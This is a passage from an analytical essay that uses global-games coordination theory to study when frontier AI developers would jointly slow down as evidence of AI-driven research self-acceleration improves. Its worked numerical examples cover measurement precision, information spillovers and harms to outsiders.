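Once developers share an informative prior, the slowing threshold depends on how precise their evidence is. The table gives the equation's solutions for T = 0.6 and τ_θ = 1, first for developers that doubted self-acceleration was strong before they measured it (μ = 0.3), then for developers that already thought it was strong (μ = 0.9).

| Shared prior | Precision τ | Slowing threshold θ* | Signal at which a developer slows, x* | Chance under the prior that θ is above θ* |
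|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, μ = 0.3 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.67 | 31% |
| Sceptical, μ = 0.3 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 35% |
| Sceptical, μ = 0.3 | 16 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 37% |
| Alarmed, μ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 67% |
| Alarmed, μ = 0.9 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 64% |
| Alarmed, μ = 0.9 | 16 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 63% |

Better evidence makes sceptical developers slow earlier and alarmed developers slow later, moving both thresholds towards T, which is 0.6. The prior's weight in a developer's beliefs falls from one-half when τ is 1 to one-seventeenth when τ is 16. A sceptical developer with poor instruments discounts its own high reading and also expects its rivals to discount theirs, so a developer in the first row needs a signal of 1.67, far above T, before it will slow. Better instruments weaken both effects. For alarmed developers, the prior encourages slowing in the same two ways, and good private evidence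 weakens that encouragement.

Greater precision has a modest effect on outcomes in this example, as the last column shows. Sixteen times the precision raises the chance that the slowdown holds from 31% to 37% in the sceptical case and lowers it from 67% to 63% in the alarmed case.

The prior mean that divides the two cases, where extra precision stops lowering the threshold and starts raising it, isn't exactly T. Szkup and Trevino give a formula for it. For T = 0.6 and τ_θ = 1, it is about 0.75 when τ is 1 and 0.66 when τ is 16. For prior means between those values, the threshold can fall and then rise as τ grows. With μ = 0.7, it falls from 0.603 to 0.590 as τ goes from 1 to 4, then rises to 0.593 at 16. Szkup and Trevino report that for T below one half, the threshold can instead rise before it falls. These reversals are small here, but they mean that knowing whether developers are sceptics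 does not always tell us which way better measurement will push them.

### When shared evidence brings back two outcomes

The equation has a single solution whenever

τ > τ_θ²/(2π).

The left side of the threshold equation rises with θ* at a slope of at most τ_θ/√(2πτ). If this bound is below 1, the curve can cross the 45-degree line only once. When τ_θ, the precision of developers' common prior, is 1, a private precision τ above 0.16 is enough. The private precision required grows with the square of τ_θ, so doubling τ_θ quadruples it.

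Suppose T = 0.5, μ = 0.5 and τ_θ = 4, while private signals have a precision of only 1, below the 2.55 needed to guarantee a single threshold. The equation then has three solutions, at about 0.03, 0.50 and 0.97. With the same evidence, the same developers could slow at almost any sign of self-acceleration or continue despite almost every sign, depending on what they expect each other to do. Raising private precision to 4 leaves only the threshold of 0.50.

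Published measurements, such as Anthropic's index of AI-led research and METR's task horizons, count towards τ_θ because every developer sees them and knows that its rivals do too. If published evidence became very good while private evidence stayed poor, the model would no longer predict a threshold. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) lists a related criticism of the whole approach. A unique equilibrium depends on how precise private signals are relative to public ones, and players' own behaviour can create public information, as trading does through prices. Releases or chip purchases might do the same among AI developers, since each company can draw conclusions from the pace of its rivals'.

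### Shared errors and changing stakes

The model assumes that developers' errors are independent, which is doubtful if they all use the same kind of instrument. At τ = 16, the sceptical developers slow down when their signals are above 0.72. If every instrument overstates θ by 0.2 and nobody knows it, more of them get such signals at any given θ, and the slowdown holds from θ = 0.51 instead of 0.63. If every instrument understates θ by 0.2, as trials might if they lose their most AI-dependent tasks, the threshold rises to 0.75. A shared bias of that size moves the threshold about as much as a sixteenfold change in precision does.

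A change in the stakes also changes what developers expect of each other. *Multiplier effect and comparative statics in global games of regime change* (Szkup, 2020) splits the effect of any such change into a direct part, with beliefs held fixed, and a multiplier that comes from the adjustment of beliefs. Suppose a government compensates developers that slow alone, which cuts T from 0.6 to 0.5. If the sceptical developers at τ = 16 still believed that a slowdown needs θ to be above 0.635, their greater willingness to slow would lower the true threshold to 0.595. But each can see that the others have become more willing too, and once beliefs adjust, the threshold settles at 0.522. About two-thirds of the total fall comes from the multiplier.

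The model also makes the strong simplification that the payoff from slowing is 1 − T at every θ above the threshold and −T at every θ below it. In *Information Quality and Crises in Regime-Change Games*, Iachan and Nenov (2014) let payoffs vary with θ. They prove that with a flat prior, precision then does matter, and the direction of its effect depends on which payoff varies more. If the gain from a slowdown that holds is more sensitive to θ than the loss from one that fails, noisier evidence brings slowing forward and better evidence delays it, because poor evidence leaves open the possibility that θ is very high and the gain very large. If the loss shrinks with θ and is more sensitive to it than the gain is, better evidence brings slowing forward, because poor evidence leaves open the possibility that θ is very low and the loss very large. Their result covers only losses that stay the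 same or shrink as θ rises. Among AI developers the loss might well grow with θ instead, since a developer that slows alone falls behind faster when research is accelerating.

### A handful of developers

The model has a continuum of developers, so no single one affects the outcome, but frontier AI has a few leading developers, and each of them affects it.

The flat-prior argument can be adapted to a small field in which measurement errors are tiny. A developer at the cutoff then treats every number of slowing rivals as equally likely. Suppose there are three equal developers and T = 0.6. If θ is between one-third and two-thirds, two of the three must slow, so a developer that slows needs at least one of its two rivals to join it. The chance of that is two-thirds, which is above T, so slowing is worthwhile. If θ is below one-third, all three must slow, and the chance that both rivals join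 is only one-third. The threshold is therefore 0.33. The same calculation gives 0.5 for six equal developers, and the threshold approaches 0.6 as the number grows. The threshold is lower with fewer developers because each one supplies a larger share of the critical mass itself.

Uniqueness doesn't depend on a large field. Pauzner and co-authors prove that, as errors vanish, a broad class of coordination games has a single surviving strategy for any number of players and actions. They add that the surviving strategy may depend on the fine details of the errors. For some payoffs, then, the outcome could change with the shape of the measurement error even when the error is tiny.

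Real developers also differ from each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two countries weighing a moratorium, and the front-runner's willingness to pause depends on its lead. The more likely it is to lose the race, the worse a catastrophe must be before it prefers a joint moratorium to racing. A single threshold for the whole industry is an average over companies that would slow down at different points.

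### Whether developers want to slow when others do

The model assumes that a developer benefits more from slowing when others also slow, and that developers that keep racing gain nothing from others' slowdown. The second assumption fits AI development least well, because a developer that keeps racing might benefit from the added safety and might also take the lead from those that slowed.

Free-riding can eliminate the coordination game. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (2013) analyzes a public good that appears once enough players contribute and then benefits everyone equally. A player gains by contributing only if its contribution decides whether the good appears. Otherwise it does better by keeping its money. Among many small developers, no single one decides the outcome, so none would slow.

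In intermediate cases, a racer receives some benefit b when a slowdown holds, which raises the confidence a developer needs before it slows. The advantage of slowing over racing is then 1 − T − b if the slowdown holds and −T if it fails, so the developer needs a confidence of T/(1 − b). With T = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the required confidence is 0.75, and the threshold for sceptical developers at τ = 16 rises from 0.63 to 0.79. With the same T, a developer would have to be certain at b = 0.4, and would never slow at a higher b.

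Two models from 2026 differ on which case describes AI developers. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, when risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. Disaster ends both firms' profits, and its risk depends only on how far the leading firm has gone. A firm that stops alone therefore gives up profits without reducing the danger, but if its rival has stopped, it can end the danger by stopping too. The slowing threshold needs this structure, even though racers in the model gain when a rival stops.

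Their numerical example, which sets the disaster hazard at ten times the discount rate, suggests that T could be low. If we put into their formulas an average delay of four periods before a firm notices that its rival has stopped, a firm would agree to stop at a common date even if it were only about 7% sure that its rival was rational and would stop too. The figure is this low because they chose a very high hazard, and a firm would need more trust if the hazard were lower.

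*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, reaches a much less hopeful result. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power goes to capability research. They share the risk of a catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize that favours whoever arrives first. In the baseline, racing labs put 50% of their computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The paper assumes this 75% rather than estimating it. A common rule would cut research to 0.06% of computing power and the risk to 6%. If only one lab adopts 0.06%, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35%. The risk then falls to 57%, and this reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves.

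Gan's payoff formula also shows what a lab would do if its rivals held back. The table applies the formula to a lab that can choose only 0.06% or 50%, with its rivals fixed at one of those two levels. Payoffs are in units of the value a surviving lab keeps, not counting the prize.

| | Both rivals restrain | Both rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| Lab restrains | 1.6 | 0.34 |
| Lab races | 2.2 | 0.48 |

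Racing is better in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Gan's paper also concludes that a voluntary pledge would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

The two models differ partly in where the danger comes from. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, only the most advanced system matters, so one lab's restraint achieves nothing until the other joins. In Gan's baseline, each of the three labs contributes a third of the hazard, so a lab that slows removes its own part whatever the rest do, and a rival's restraint gives it no extra safety reason to slow. For self-acceleration, *Racing to Ruin* fits better if the danger is that some system somewhere runs out of control, because the most advanced lab then sets the risk. Gan's model fits better if every lab that automates its research creates a separate chance of an accident.

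The size of the danger also matters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares players that always develop safely with players that never do. An unsafe player earns far more against a safe rival than against another unsafe player, so unsafe players gain from others' restraint. Even so, safe play and unsafe play are both equilibria when the chance that an unsafe player loses everything is between 0.515 and 0.921. Below that range only unsafe play is an equilibrium, and above it only safe play is. From the paper's payoffs, the equivalent of T is about 0.68 when that chance is 0.6 and 0.19 when it is 0.8. Strong evidence of danger can therefore work as the threshold model assumes, provided the danger is great enough to outweigh the temptation to free-ride.

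If racers' gains are large but slowing is still worthwhile for a few developers, each developer wants to slow only when too few others do. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* extends the theory to such games and finds that players switch at different cutoffs, in an order set by the differences in their payoffs. Among AI developers, a few companies would slow on modest evidence while others continued, so there would be no industry-wide threshold to measure against.

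### Slowing more than once

In the model, each developer makes a single decision at the same time as all the others. In practice, developers can slow down one month, resume the next, and watch what their rivals do in between.

When players collect information over time and can act in many periods, several equilibria can exist under the same assumptions about information that guarantee a single one in the one-shot game. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan show this in *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change*. A later version appeared in *Econometrica* as *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (2007).

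The chance to act later also makes players hesitate now. *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (2026) lets players choose between taking a risky action immediately and waiting for a second stage. If the noise isn't too large, the more they care about the second stage, the stronger the private evidence they need before acting in the first. If developers behave like this, a one-shot threshold for slowing is too low, because some developers who meet it would wait a few months to see who else slows.

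Watching rivals can make restraint easier or harder. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can change speed whenever they like, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety research and greater patience both make joint restraint easier to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* considers firms that cannot be sure their rival would ever stop. In its example, a firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news of a stop takes three periods to arrive, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If it takes one period, racing is the only equilibrium, because each firm would rather wait and check that its rival has stopped. If it takes half a period, a firm can risk stopping first and count on a rational rival to follow.

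## What better evidence is worth to one developer and to all

The threshold equation takes the precision of developers' evidence as given. In practice, each developer chooses how many trials to run, how many staff to survey and how carefully to do both, weighing the cost against the expected gain.

Szkup and Trevino add this choice as an earlier stage of the game. Each developer first picks the precision τ of its signal at a cost C(τ), then sees the signal and decides whether to slow. Every developer has some default precision at no cost. The first small improvement on it costs almost nothing, each further improvement costs more than the last, and perfect evidence is unattainable. Because the developers in the model are alike, Szkup and Trevino can prove that they all choose the same precision in equilibrium.

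The assumption that each gain in precision costs more than the last fits the instruments developers have. In the earlier example of an instrument with an unknown bias, raising the precision from 8 to 12 takes eight more observations, and raising it from 12 to 15 takes another 48. The assumption that the first gain is nearly free fits less well, since someone has to design a trial and recruit people for it before the first result comes in.

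### The two mistakes

A developer with noisy evidence can make two mistakes. It can slow down when the slowdown fails and lose T, or it can race when the slowdown would have succeeded and miss out on a gain of 1 − T. Szkup and Trevino call these Type I and Type II mistakes, and more precise evidence is worth acquiring only because it makes them less likely.

For the sceptical developers in the earlier table (T = 0.6, prior mean 0.3, prior precision 1, signal precision 4), the slowdown holds if θ is above 0.68, and each developer slows if its signal is above 0.92. Before measuring, a developer has about a 4% chance of slowing in a slowdown that fails and about a 10% chance of racing while a slowdown holds. The second mistake is more likely because the signal cutoff is so far above the threshold for θ.

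A developer with perfect evidence would slow exactly when the slowdown held, which has a 35% chance under the prior, and would gain 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 on average. The two mistakes reduce that average by 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.064, so noise removes nearly half the value to the developer of being able to slow.

### What a little more precision is worth

Let x* be the signal at which a developer is indifferent between slowing and racing. If its rivals' evidence is as precise as its own, Szkup and Trevino's formula for the value of one more unit of precision is

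√τ_θ / (2√τ(τ + τ_θ)) × φ(√τ(x* − θ*)) × φ(√τ_θ(θ* − μ)),

where φ is the height of the standard normal bell curve, about 0.4 at zero and close to nothing beyond 3 in either direction. Strictly, the formula gives the slope of the benefit at τ, so a whole extra unit is worth slightly less.

The last factor measures how likely it is, under the prior, that the true strength of self-acceleration lies right at the threshold. The middle factor measures how likely a developer's signal is to land right at its cutoff when that happens. Their product gives the likelihood of a borderline case, in which the slowdown only just holds or fails and the developer can hardly decide whether to join. A slightly more precise signal turns a wrong decision into a right one only in such cases. The first factor is there because each extra unit of precision reduces the error by less than the one before. Once precision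 is high, doubling it cuts that factor to about a third.

T doesn't appear in the formula, although it determines how much a developer loses from each mistake. This is because a developer at its cutoff puts probability T on the slowdown holding, which makes its expected loss from slowing equal to its expected loss from racing. T still matters indirectly, because it helps to determine x* and θ*.

The table applies the formula to developers that differ only in their prior mean. All have a precision of 4, with T = 0.6 and τ_θ = 1 as before.

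| Prior mean μ | Slowing threshold θ* | Chance under the prior that a slowdown holds | Value of one more unit of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.89 | 3% | 0.0006 |
| −0.5 | 0.83 | 9% | 0.0021 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 35% | 0.0066 |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 54% | 0.0077 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 69% | 0.0071 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 96% | 0.0015 |

Each value is a share of the sum of the gain from a slowdown that holds and the loss from one that fails. If that sum were $10 billion, an extra unit of precision would be worth $66 million to a developer with a prior mean of 0.3 and $6 million to one with a prior mean of −1. So a developer that firmly believes self-acceleration is remote has about nine-tenths less motive to check.

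Better evidence is worth little to the firm sceptic in the first row. It thinks θ is very unlikely to be near the threshold, so a measurement would settle little. It also sets a very high cutoff, 1.50, which it expects its signal to pass about 1% of the time. Because it almost never slows, it already avoids almost every failed slowdown, and a better instrument would save it little more. Even perfect evidence would be worth only 0.4 × 0.03, or about 0.012, against 0.14 for the milder sceptic. Better evidence is also worth little in the last row, where developers are so sure a slowdown will hold that they would hardly check the evidence before joining it.

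For a confident developer, extra precision can be worth less when a measurement is weak than when it is stronger. Suppose the firm sceptic and its rivals have a precision of only 1. Its cutoff is then 3.3, and it expects a signal that high about once in a thousand tries, so a small improvement would almost never change what it does. An extra unit of precision is worth about 0.0003 at that point and about 0.0007 at a precision of 3, before its value starts to fall. Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first small amounts of information can be nearly worthless. *Information Acquisition in Global Games of Regime Change (Online Appendix)* (Szkup and Trevino, 2015) assumes a default precision high enough to exclude this region, so its general results don't cover a sceptic with very poor evidence.

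The formula values evidence using the developer's own beliefs, which may be wrong. The sceptics put the chance that θ exceeds their threshold of 0.89 at 3%, but someone whose prior mean was 0.3 would put it at 28%. That person would think the sceptics badly need to check, but the sceptics have no reason to agree until they have checked.

### What each developer leaves out

The model has very many developers, so each one treats the slowing threshold as fixed when it decides how well to measure. But if they all measure better, the threshold moves and changes everyone's payoff. Szkup and Trevino call this effect a spillover.

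The spillover can be calculated for the sceptics with a prior mean of 0.3. If every developer raised its precision from 4 by one unit, the threshold would at first fall by about 0.013 per unit. The lower threshold changes the result only if θ lies in the narrow strip between the old and new thresholds. The prior's density there is 0.37, and at the threshold 32% of developers are slowing. Each of them gains 1 when the result changes, because its payoff rises from −T to 1 − T. The spillover is therefore 0.013 × 0.37 × 0.32, or about 0.0016 per developer. A developer counts the 0.0066 it gains from avoiding its own mistakes but not the 0.0016, so it gathers too little evidence.

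"Too little" here means less precision than would give developers the highest average payoff if they all had to choose the same level. This benchmark assumes they still keep their results to themselves and decide separately whether to slow. Sharing results, as in the opening section's example of a published measurement, would bring additional savings not counted here.

Szkup and Trevino's Proposition 2 establishes that the equilibrium precision is inefficient except when the prior mean equals one particular value,

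μᴱ = Φ[√(τ/(τ + τ_θ)) Φ⁻¹(T)] + Φ⁻¹(T)/√(τ + τ_θ),

with τ set at the precision that developers choose in equilibrium. Proposition 3 gives the direction. If the prior mean is below μᴱ, developers measure too little, in the sense that all of them would gain if each measured slightly more. If it is above μᴱ, they measure too much. With T = 0.6, τ_θ = 1 and τ = 4, the boundary is 0.59 + 0.11, or about 0.70.

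These theorems apply to identical players who meet the model's assumptions. Whether AI developers lie below the boundary depends on what they believe about θ, and nobody has measured those beliefs. A developer whose leaders say publicly that AI is already speeding up its research might be on either side of it, because a large speedup doesn't by itself mean a high θ.

### How developers can measure too much

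Better evidence always helps the developer that gets it, but it can leave everyone worse off by making coordination harder. Take the alarmed developers from the earlier table, whose prior mean is 0.9, and suppose the true θ is 0.5, so that a slowdown needs half of them. If their signals have a precision of only 1, they rely mostly on their shared alarm, and each knows that the others do too. They slow on any signal above 0.40, which 54% of them get, so the slowdown holds. If the precision is 16, each relies more on its own evidence and slows only on a signal above 0.62. Only 32% get one, so the slowdown fails.

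No developer could have prevented this by measuring less, since its own precision has no effect on the threshold. Each developer measures more precisely to avoid mistakes, and together they weaken the common belief that had sustained the slowdown. At a precision of 4, an extra unit raises the payoff of the alarmed developer that adds it by 0.0074. If all of them add a unit, the rise in the threshold lowers each one's payoff by 0.0013.

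Iachan and Nenov find the same division in a wider class of these games. More precise private evidence benefits each player directly, because the player can fit its action better to the true state. It also has an indirect effect through the common threshold. Players ignore this effect, which can help or hurt them. In this wider class, payoffs vary with the state, so the prior mean alone doesn't determine whether the threshold rises or falls, and the boundary for developers may be far from 0.70.

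Proposition 3 also covers only small changes. When T is above one half, Szkup and Trevino prove in the online appendix that it gives the right direction for large changes too. When T is below one half, it may give the wrong direction for prior means in a band just under T. In their example, with T = 0.25 and a prior mean of 0.0755, average payoffs fall, then rise, then fall again as everyone's precision rises from the default. They fall at first because better evidence raises the threshold steeply, which makes slowdowns rarer. They then rise because the saving from fewer mistakes outweighs this effect, and finally fall because the cost of measuring outweighs the saving. Developers in such a case could gain from measuring a little more than they do and still be better off not measuring at all. T might well be that low for AI developers, as it is in Fudenberg and Koh's example with a very high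 disaster hazard.

Experiments suggest that people tend to buy too much information. In Szkup and Trevino (2025), *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, pairs of subjects tried to choose numbers close both to an unknown state and to each other's choice. Each subject could first pay for a more precise private signal. The precision they chose clustered around two levels, the equilibrium prediction and a level well above it. Subjects who bought too much precision earned no more from the game itself, so they lost the extra money they spent. The same clusters appeared when subjects played alone, so coordination can't be the main cause. This is weak evidence about a frontier developer, because the experiment used a different kind of coordination game, without a threshold to cross, and none of the subjects had a regulator or a board that might read the result.

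After seeing its first results, a developer can also decide how much more to measure. Liao and Szkup (2026), in *Coordination with sequential information acquisition*, find that too many players with high estimates of the state, and too few with low ones, go on to gather more evidence. If developers behave like this, those that stop too early will be the ones whose first results were reassuring.

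### How large the shortfall is

The size of the shortfall depends on the cost of precision, which the theorems don't specify. Suppose the default precision is 1 and precision τ costs 0.0011(τ − 1)². This schedule is invented, and it makes a precision of 4 cost about 1% of the total at stake. Sceptics with a prior mean of 0.3 then individually choose 4. Acting together to maximise their average payoff, they would choose 4.3, which lowers the slowing threshold by less than 0.01. Even if the cost of an extra unit barely rose beyond a precision of 4, they would choose only about 4.7.

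The firm sceptics, with a prior mean of −1, choose a precision of 1.2, hardly better than the default. They would still choose about 1.2 if they acted together, so their beliefs, rather than a lack of coordination, explain why they measure so little.

Even these gaps are probably too large, because the model treats the industry as a continuum of tiny developers. With four equal developers, each does a quarter of the industry's measuring, so each should take roughly a quarter of the spillover into account if its rivals can see how well it measures.

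So the theorems support the claim that doubtful developers measure too little, but in this example the shortfall is small if we count only developers' interests.

### When the harm falls on outsiders

Szkup and Trevino's benchmark is the average payoff of the players. That may be close enough for investors in a project, but many of the harms from AI fall on third parties, whom the theorems don't cover. The extension below adds them to the model.

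Let outsiders gain h whenever a slowdown holds, in the same units as a developer's payoff. When better evidence lowers the threshold, a slowdown now holds in the strip that the threshold has crossed. The benefit there is h plus the share of developers slowing, instead of that share alone, so the spillover becomes

−(change in θ* per unit of precision) × √τ_θ φ(√τ_θ(θ* − μ)) × (1 − θ* + h).

If outsiders have five times as much at stake as a developer does (h = 5), the spillover for sceptics with a prior mean of 0.3 rises from 0.0016 to 0.027, which is four times the private value of measuring. For the firm sceptics, the spillover is about fourteen times the private value at the same precision of 4.

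Using the same invented costs, the table compares what developers would buy with what would be best, first for developers alone and then for everyone.

| Prior mean μ | Precision each developer buys | Best precision for developers as a group | Best precision counting outsiders, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 1 (the default) |

In the first two rows, counting the benefits to outsiders turns a slight shortfall into a large one. In the first row, developers add hardly any precision beyond the default, and no agreement among them would fix the shortfall, because the people who would benefit aren't party to the agreement.

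The last row shows the opposite effect. Outsiders' stake multiplies the spillover without changing its sign, so the boundary stays at about 0.70. If developers are already alarmed, better private evidence makes a slowdown less likely to hold, which hurts outsiders who want one. In this example, those outsiders would prefer that alarmed developers acquired no precision at all, even if it were free. Concern for the public therefore justifies more measurement only if developers are doubtful to begin with.

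In the first two rows, better measurement adds a small chance of a large benefit. Raising the firm sceptics' precision from 1.2 to 4.8 increases the chance that a slowdown holds from 2.4% to 3.1%, and raising the milder sceptics' from 4.0 to 7.1 increases it from 35% to 36%. Better measurement looks worthwhile in these rows only because h is large.

This calculation counts outsiders' stake only at the threshold. If θ is far above the threshold, the slowdown holds even without better evidence, so the worst cases add nothing to the value of that evidence. Someone who fears a catastrophe at very high θ, but thinks fast research is harmless or even useful at θ = 0.68, would set h near or below zero.

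The public may also gain when a slowdown doesn't hold. In Gan's model, every lab that races adds its own share of the danger, so the public gains whenever any lab slows, even one that slows alone and regrets it. The benefit then depends on the average share of developers that slow. For sceptics with a prior mean of 0.3, that share rises from 17% at a precision of 1 to 29% at 4 and 34% at 16, while the chance that a slowdown holds rises by only six points over the same range. For the alarmed developers, the share falls from 64% to 61%. These effects are in the same direction as before, but the case for measuring is stronger when developers are sceptical.

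Governments can also act on the evidence themselves, by preparing for faster progress or by changing what developers stand to lose. The argument so far leaves this out because it assumes that outsiders can only wait to see whether developers slow. Chan and colleagues argue that decision makers need data on how far AI research is automated to choose suitable safety measures and track the pace of development, and they want governments to support the tracking. This benefit exists whether developers are doubtful or alarmed, because it doesn't depend on the evidence changing whether they slow. But outsiders have to see the results, so a developer that measures carefully and keeps the results private provides none of this benefit.

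## Whether developers can settle together on not knowing

How much a developer gains from measuring also depends on whether its rivals measure. In the threshold model this dependence is weak, and every developer ends up with some evidence. When a test has a fixed price, the dependence can be so strong that no developer gets any evidence, even though all of them would do better with it.

Suppose two developers think there is a 30% chance that self-acceleration is strong. If it is strong and both slow down, each gains 4. A developer that slows down in any other case loses 3, and one that races gets 0. Each can run a private test that shows for certain whether self-acceleration is strong, but running it lowers that developer's payoff by 0.5. These numbers are invented.

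As in the opening section's example, there is an equilibrium in which neither developer tests. Both then race and get 0, and a test result would not help a developer whose rival races. Slowing without a test would be a mistake even if the rival did the same, since the expected payoff would be 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.9.

If both test and slow on a strong result, each expects 0.3 × 4 − 0.5 = 0.7. A developer that skipped the test would avoid the 0.5 deduction, but could then only race, for a payoff of 0, or slow without knowing the result, for −0.9. So both testing is also an equilibrium, and both developers prefer it.

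Whether the test is worth buying depends on the developer's confidence in its rival as well as on the price. If a developer thinks its rival will test, and slow on a strong result, with probability q, then slowing on a strong result brings it 7q − 3. The test is worth buying only if 0.3 × (7q − 3) is more than 0.5, so q must be above two-thirds. A subsidy would remove only part of the problem, because even if the test were free, a strong result could persuade the developer to slow only if q were above 43%.

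The developers can agree to find out without an enforceable contract, because each gains by testing and acting on the result once it believes the other will do the same. One developer might create that belief by running the test openly, since it would give up 0.5 for nothing unless it meant to slow down after a strong result. In practice, this would be a weaker signal, because companies also measure productivity to plan hiring and computing.

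### When a racer gains from its rival's restraint

So far, a developer that races has gained nothing when its rival slows down. Suppose instead that it gains g when self-acceleration is strong. If g is above 4, taking the lead is worth more to a developer than a joint slowdown, so it would race even after a strong result. The test then has no value because no result could change what the developer does, and the only equilibrium is for both to race without testing. Ignorance does no harm in this prisoner's dilemma, since informed developers would race too.

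The equilibrium in which both developers test disappears once g exceeds about 2.33, well before it reaches 4. A developer that expects its rival to test can skip the test, race, and collect g with probability 0.3, which above that threshold beats the 0.7 it would get by testing. At g = 3, two developers that both knew self-acceleration was strong could still sustain a slowdown, because each would get 4 by slowing down and only 3 by racing. But neither would pay 0.5 to find out, since racing without testing brings 0.9 on average. The price would have to fall below 0.3 before both could test in equilibrium.

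A government that saw developers neglecting a test would therefore need to know why. In the first version of the example, reassurance about the rival is enough to get them to run it. If g is between 2.33 and 4, the test's price also matters. If g is above 4, neither reassurance nor a free test would change their decision.

### When one developer's measuring makes another's more valuable

Information choices are strategic complements when each player's evidence becomes more valuable as the others get more of it. Hellwig and Veldkamp (2006), in *Knowing What Others Know*, prove that this happens when actions are complements in a game with smooth payoffs. Each of many players picks a number, and their loss depends on its distance from an unknown state, with weight 1 − r, and from the average of everyone's numbers, with weight r. When r is positive, players want to match each other and information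 becomes more valuable as more players get it, whereas when r is negative, they want to differ and it becomes less valuable.

Suppose r = 0.5 and the state has a variance of 1. If nobody else learns the state, the average stays at the common prior mean, so a player's ideal number moves only half as far as the state does. The player's expected loss from not learning the state is then 0.25. If everyone else learns the state, the average and the player's ideal number both move as far as the state does, and the expected loss is 1. At any price between 0.25 and 1, there is one equilibrium in which everybody buys the information and another in which nobody does.

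A developer would be in a game of this kind if it were choosing how much to slow, for instance what share of its computing power to move out of capability research, and wanted its choice to stay close to both the danger and the industry average. The threshold model instead treats slowing as a yes-or-no choice. A developer cares only whether θ is above the slowing threshold θ*, not how closely it tracks its rivals. Its rivals' precision matters to it only because that precision moves θ*.

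The effect is small for the mild sceptics of the earlier examples (T = 0.6, prior mean 0.3, prior precision 1). If one of them has a precision of 4 and its rivals' precision rises from 1 to 16, the value to it of one more unit of precision rises from 0.0061 to 0.0068. For a firm sceptic with a prior mean of −1, the value rises from 0.0005 to 0.0009, which is a much larger proportional increase but from a much smaller base. In both cases, better-informed rivals lower the threshold, so the sceptic thinks a borderline case is more likely.

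Rivals' evidence doesn't always have this effect. Proposition 4 of Szkup and Trevino shows that information choices are strategic complements unless the prior mean lies between T and

T + Φ⁻¹(T)/√(τ₀ + τ_θ),

where τ₀ is the default precision. For T = 0.6 and a default of 1, that is the band from 0.60 to 0.78. When T is exactly one half, the band vanishes and the choices are always complements.

Inside the band, a poorly informed developer with well-informed rivals worries more about joining a slowdown that fails than about missing one that holds, because T is above one half. If its rivals' evidence improves further, the threshold rises and a slowdown becomes less likely, so the developer grows more wary of slowing and evidence becomes less useful to it.

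In this example, with a prior mean of 0.7, raising rivals' precision from 4 to 16 barely moves the threshold and lowers the value of extra precision to a developer with a precision of 1 by less than a tenth of a percent. Proposition 4 shows that developers don't always want to know more when their rivals do, but it gives no reason to expect the opposite pattern. Szkup and Trevino also find that information choices in their model are never strategic substitutes, meaning that rivals' extra precision doesn't lower the value of evidence in every case.

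### One equilibrium or several

Complementarity alone doesn't produce mutual ignorance. Hellwig and Veldkamp find two equilibria when players must either buy a fixed package of information or go without. They find only one when players can choose any level of private precision at a smoothly rising cost. Each player still wants more precision when the others have more, but the returns to its own precision diminish too quickly to sustain two equilibria.

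Szkup and Trevino reach the same conclusion for threshold games by making two assumptions. The first is that a tiny improvement on the default precision costs nothing. Because that improvement is always worth something, no developer stays at the default, so mutual ignorance cannot be an equilibrium. They say they assume this so that investors always acquire some information. The second is that the default precision is high enough. When rivals add a unit of precision, a developer with good free evidence adds less than a unit in response, so the responses shrink and precision settles at a single level.

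A fixed price removes the first of these protections. Suppose sceptics have a default precision of 1, and the only instrument they can buy has a precision of 16. Adding up Szkup and Trevino's formula from 1 to 16 gives the instrument's value to one developer.

| Prior mean μ | Value if no rival has the instrument | Value if every rival has it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.063 | 0.072 |
| −1 | 0.0045 | 0.0080 |

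If the price is between the two figures in a row, everyone buying and no one buying are both equilibria. With $10 billion at stake, that range runs from about $630 million to $720 million for mild sceptics and from $45 million to $80 million for firm ones. Mild sceptics can therefore be stuck in mutual ignorance only if the price falls in quite a narrow range. The range is proportionally much wider for firm sceptics, who also have the least interest in buying.

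The two-developer example gives a wider range because it leaves out extreme cases. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that self-acceleration is so strong that a developer gains 6 by slowing, even alone. A test is then worth at least 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 whatever the rival does, which is more than the 0.5 a developer gives up to run it, so both developers test. They might still slow only in the extreme case, but they would no longer be ignorant. Both therefore stay ignorant only if each thinks that slowing alone is very unlikely to be worthwhile.

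### Choosing what to learn

In Szkup and Trevino's model, a developer chooses how precise its signal is but not what the signal is about. Yang (2015), in *Coordination with flexible information acquisition*, lets players choose both. The cost of information is proportional to the reduction in entropy, a standard measure of how uncertain a belief is. When this cost is low, the model again has several equilibria.

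The reason is that developers can all study the same narrow question. If every developer expects the slowdown to hold whenever θ is above 0.2, each wants to know only whether θ is above 0.2. If they all find that out, the slowdown does hold above 0.2, as they expected. The same is true of 0.5 or 0.9. The developers are well informed, but they could settle on a threshold so high that they would almost never slow down, and none would look for evidence about anything below it.

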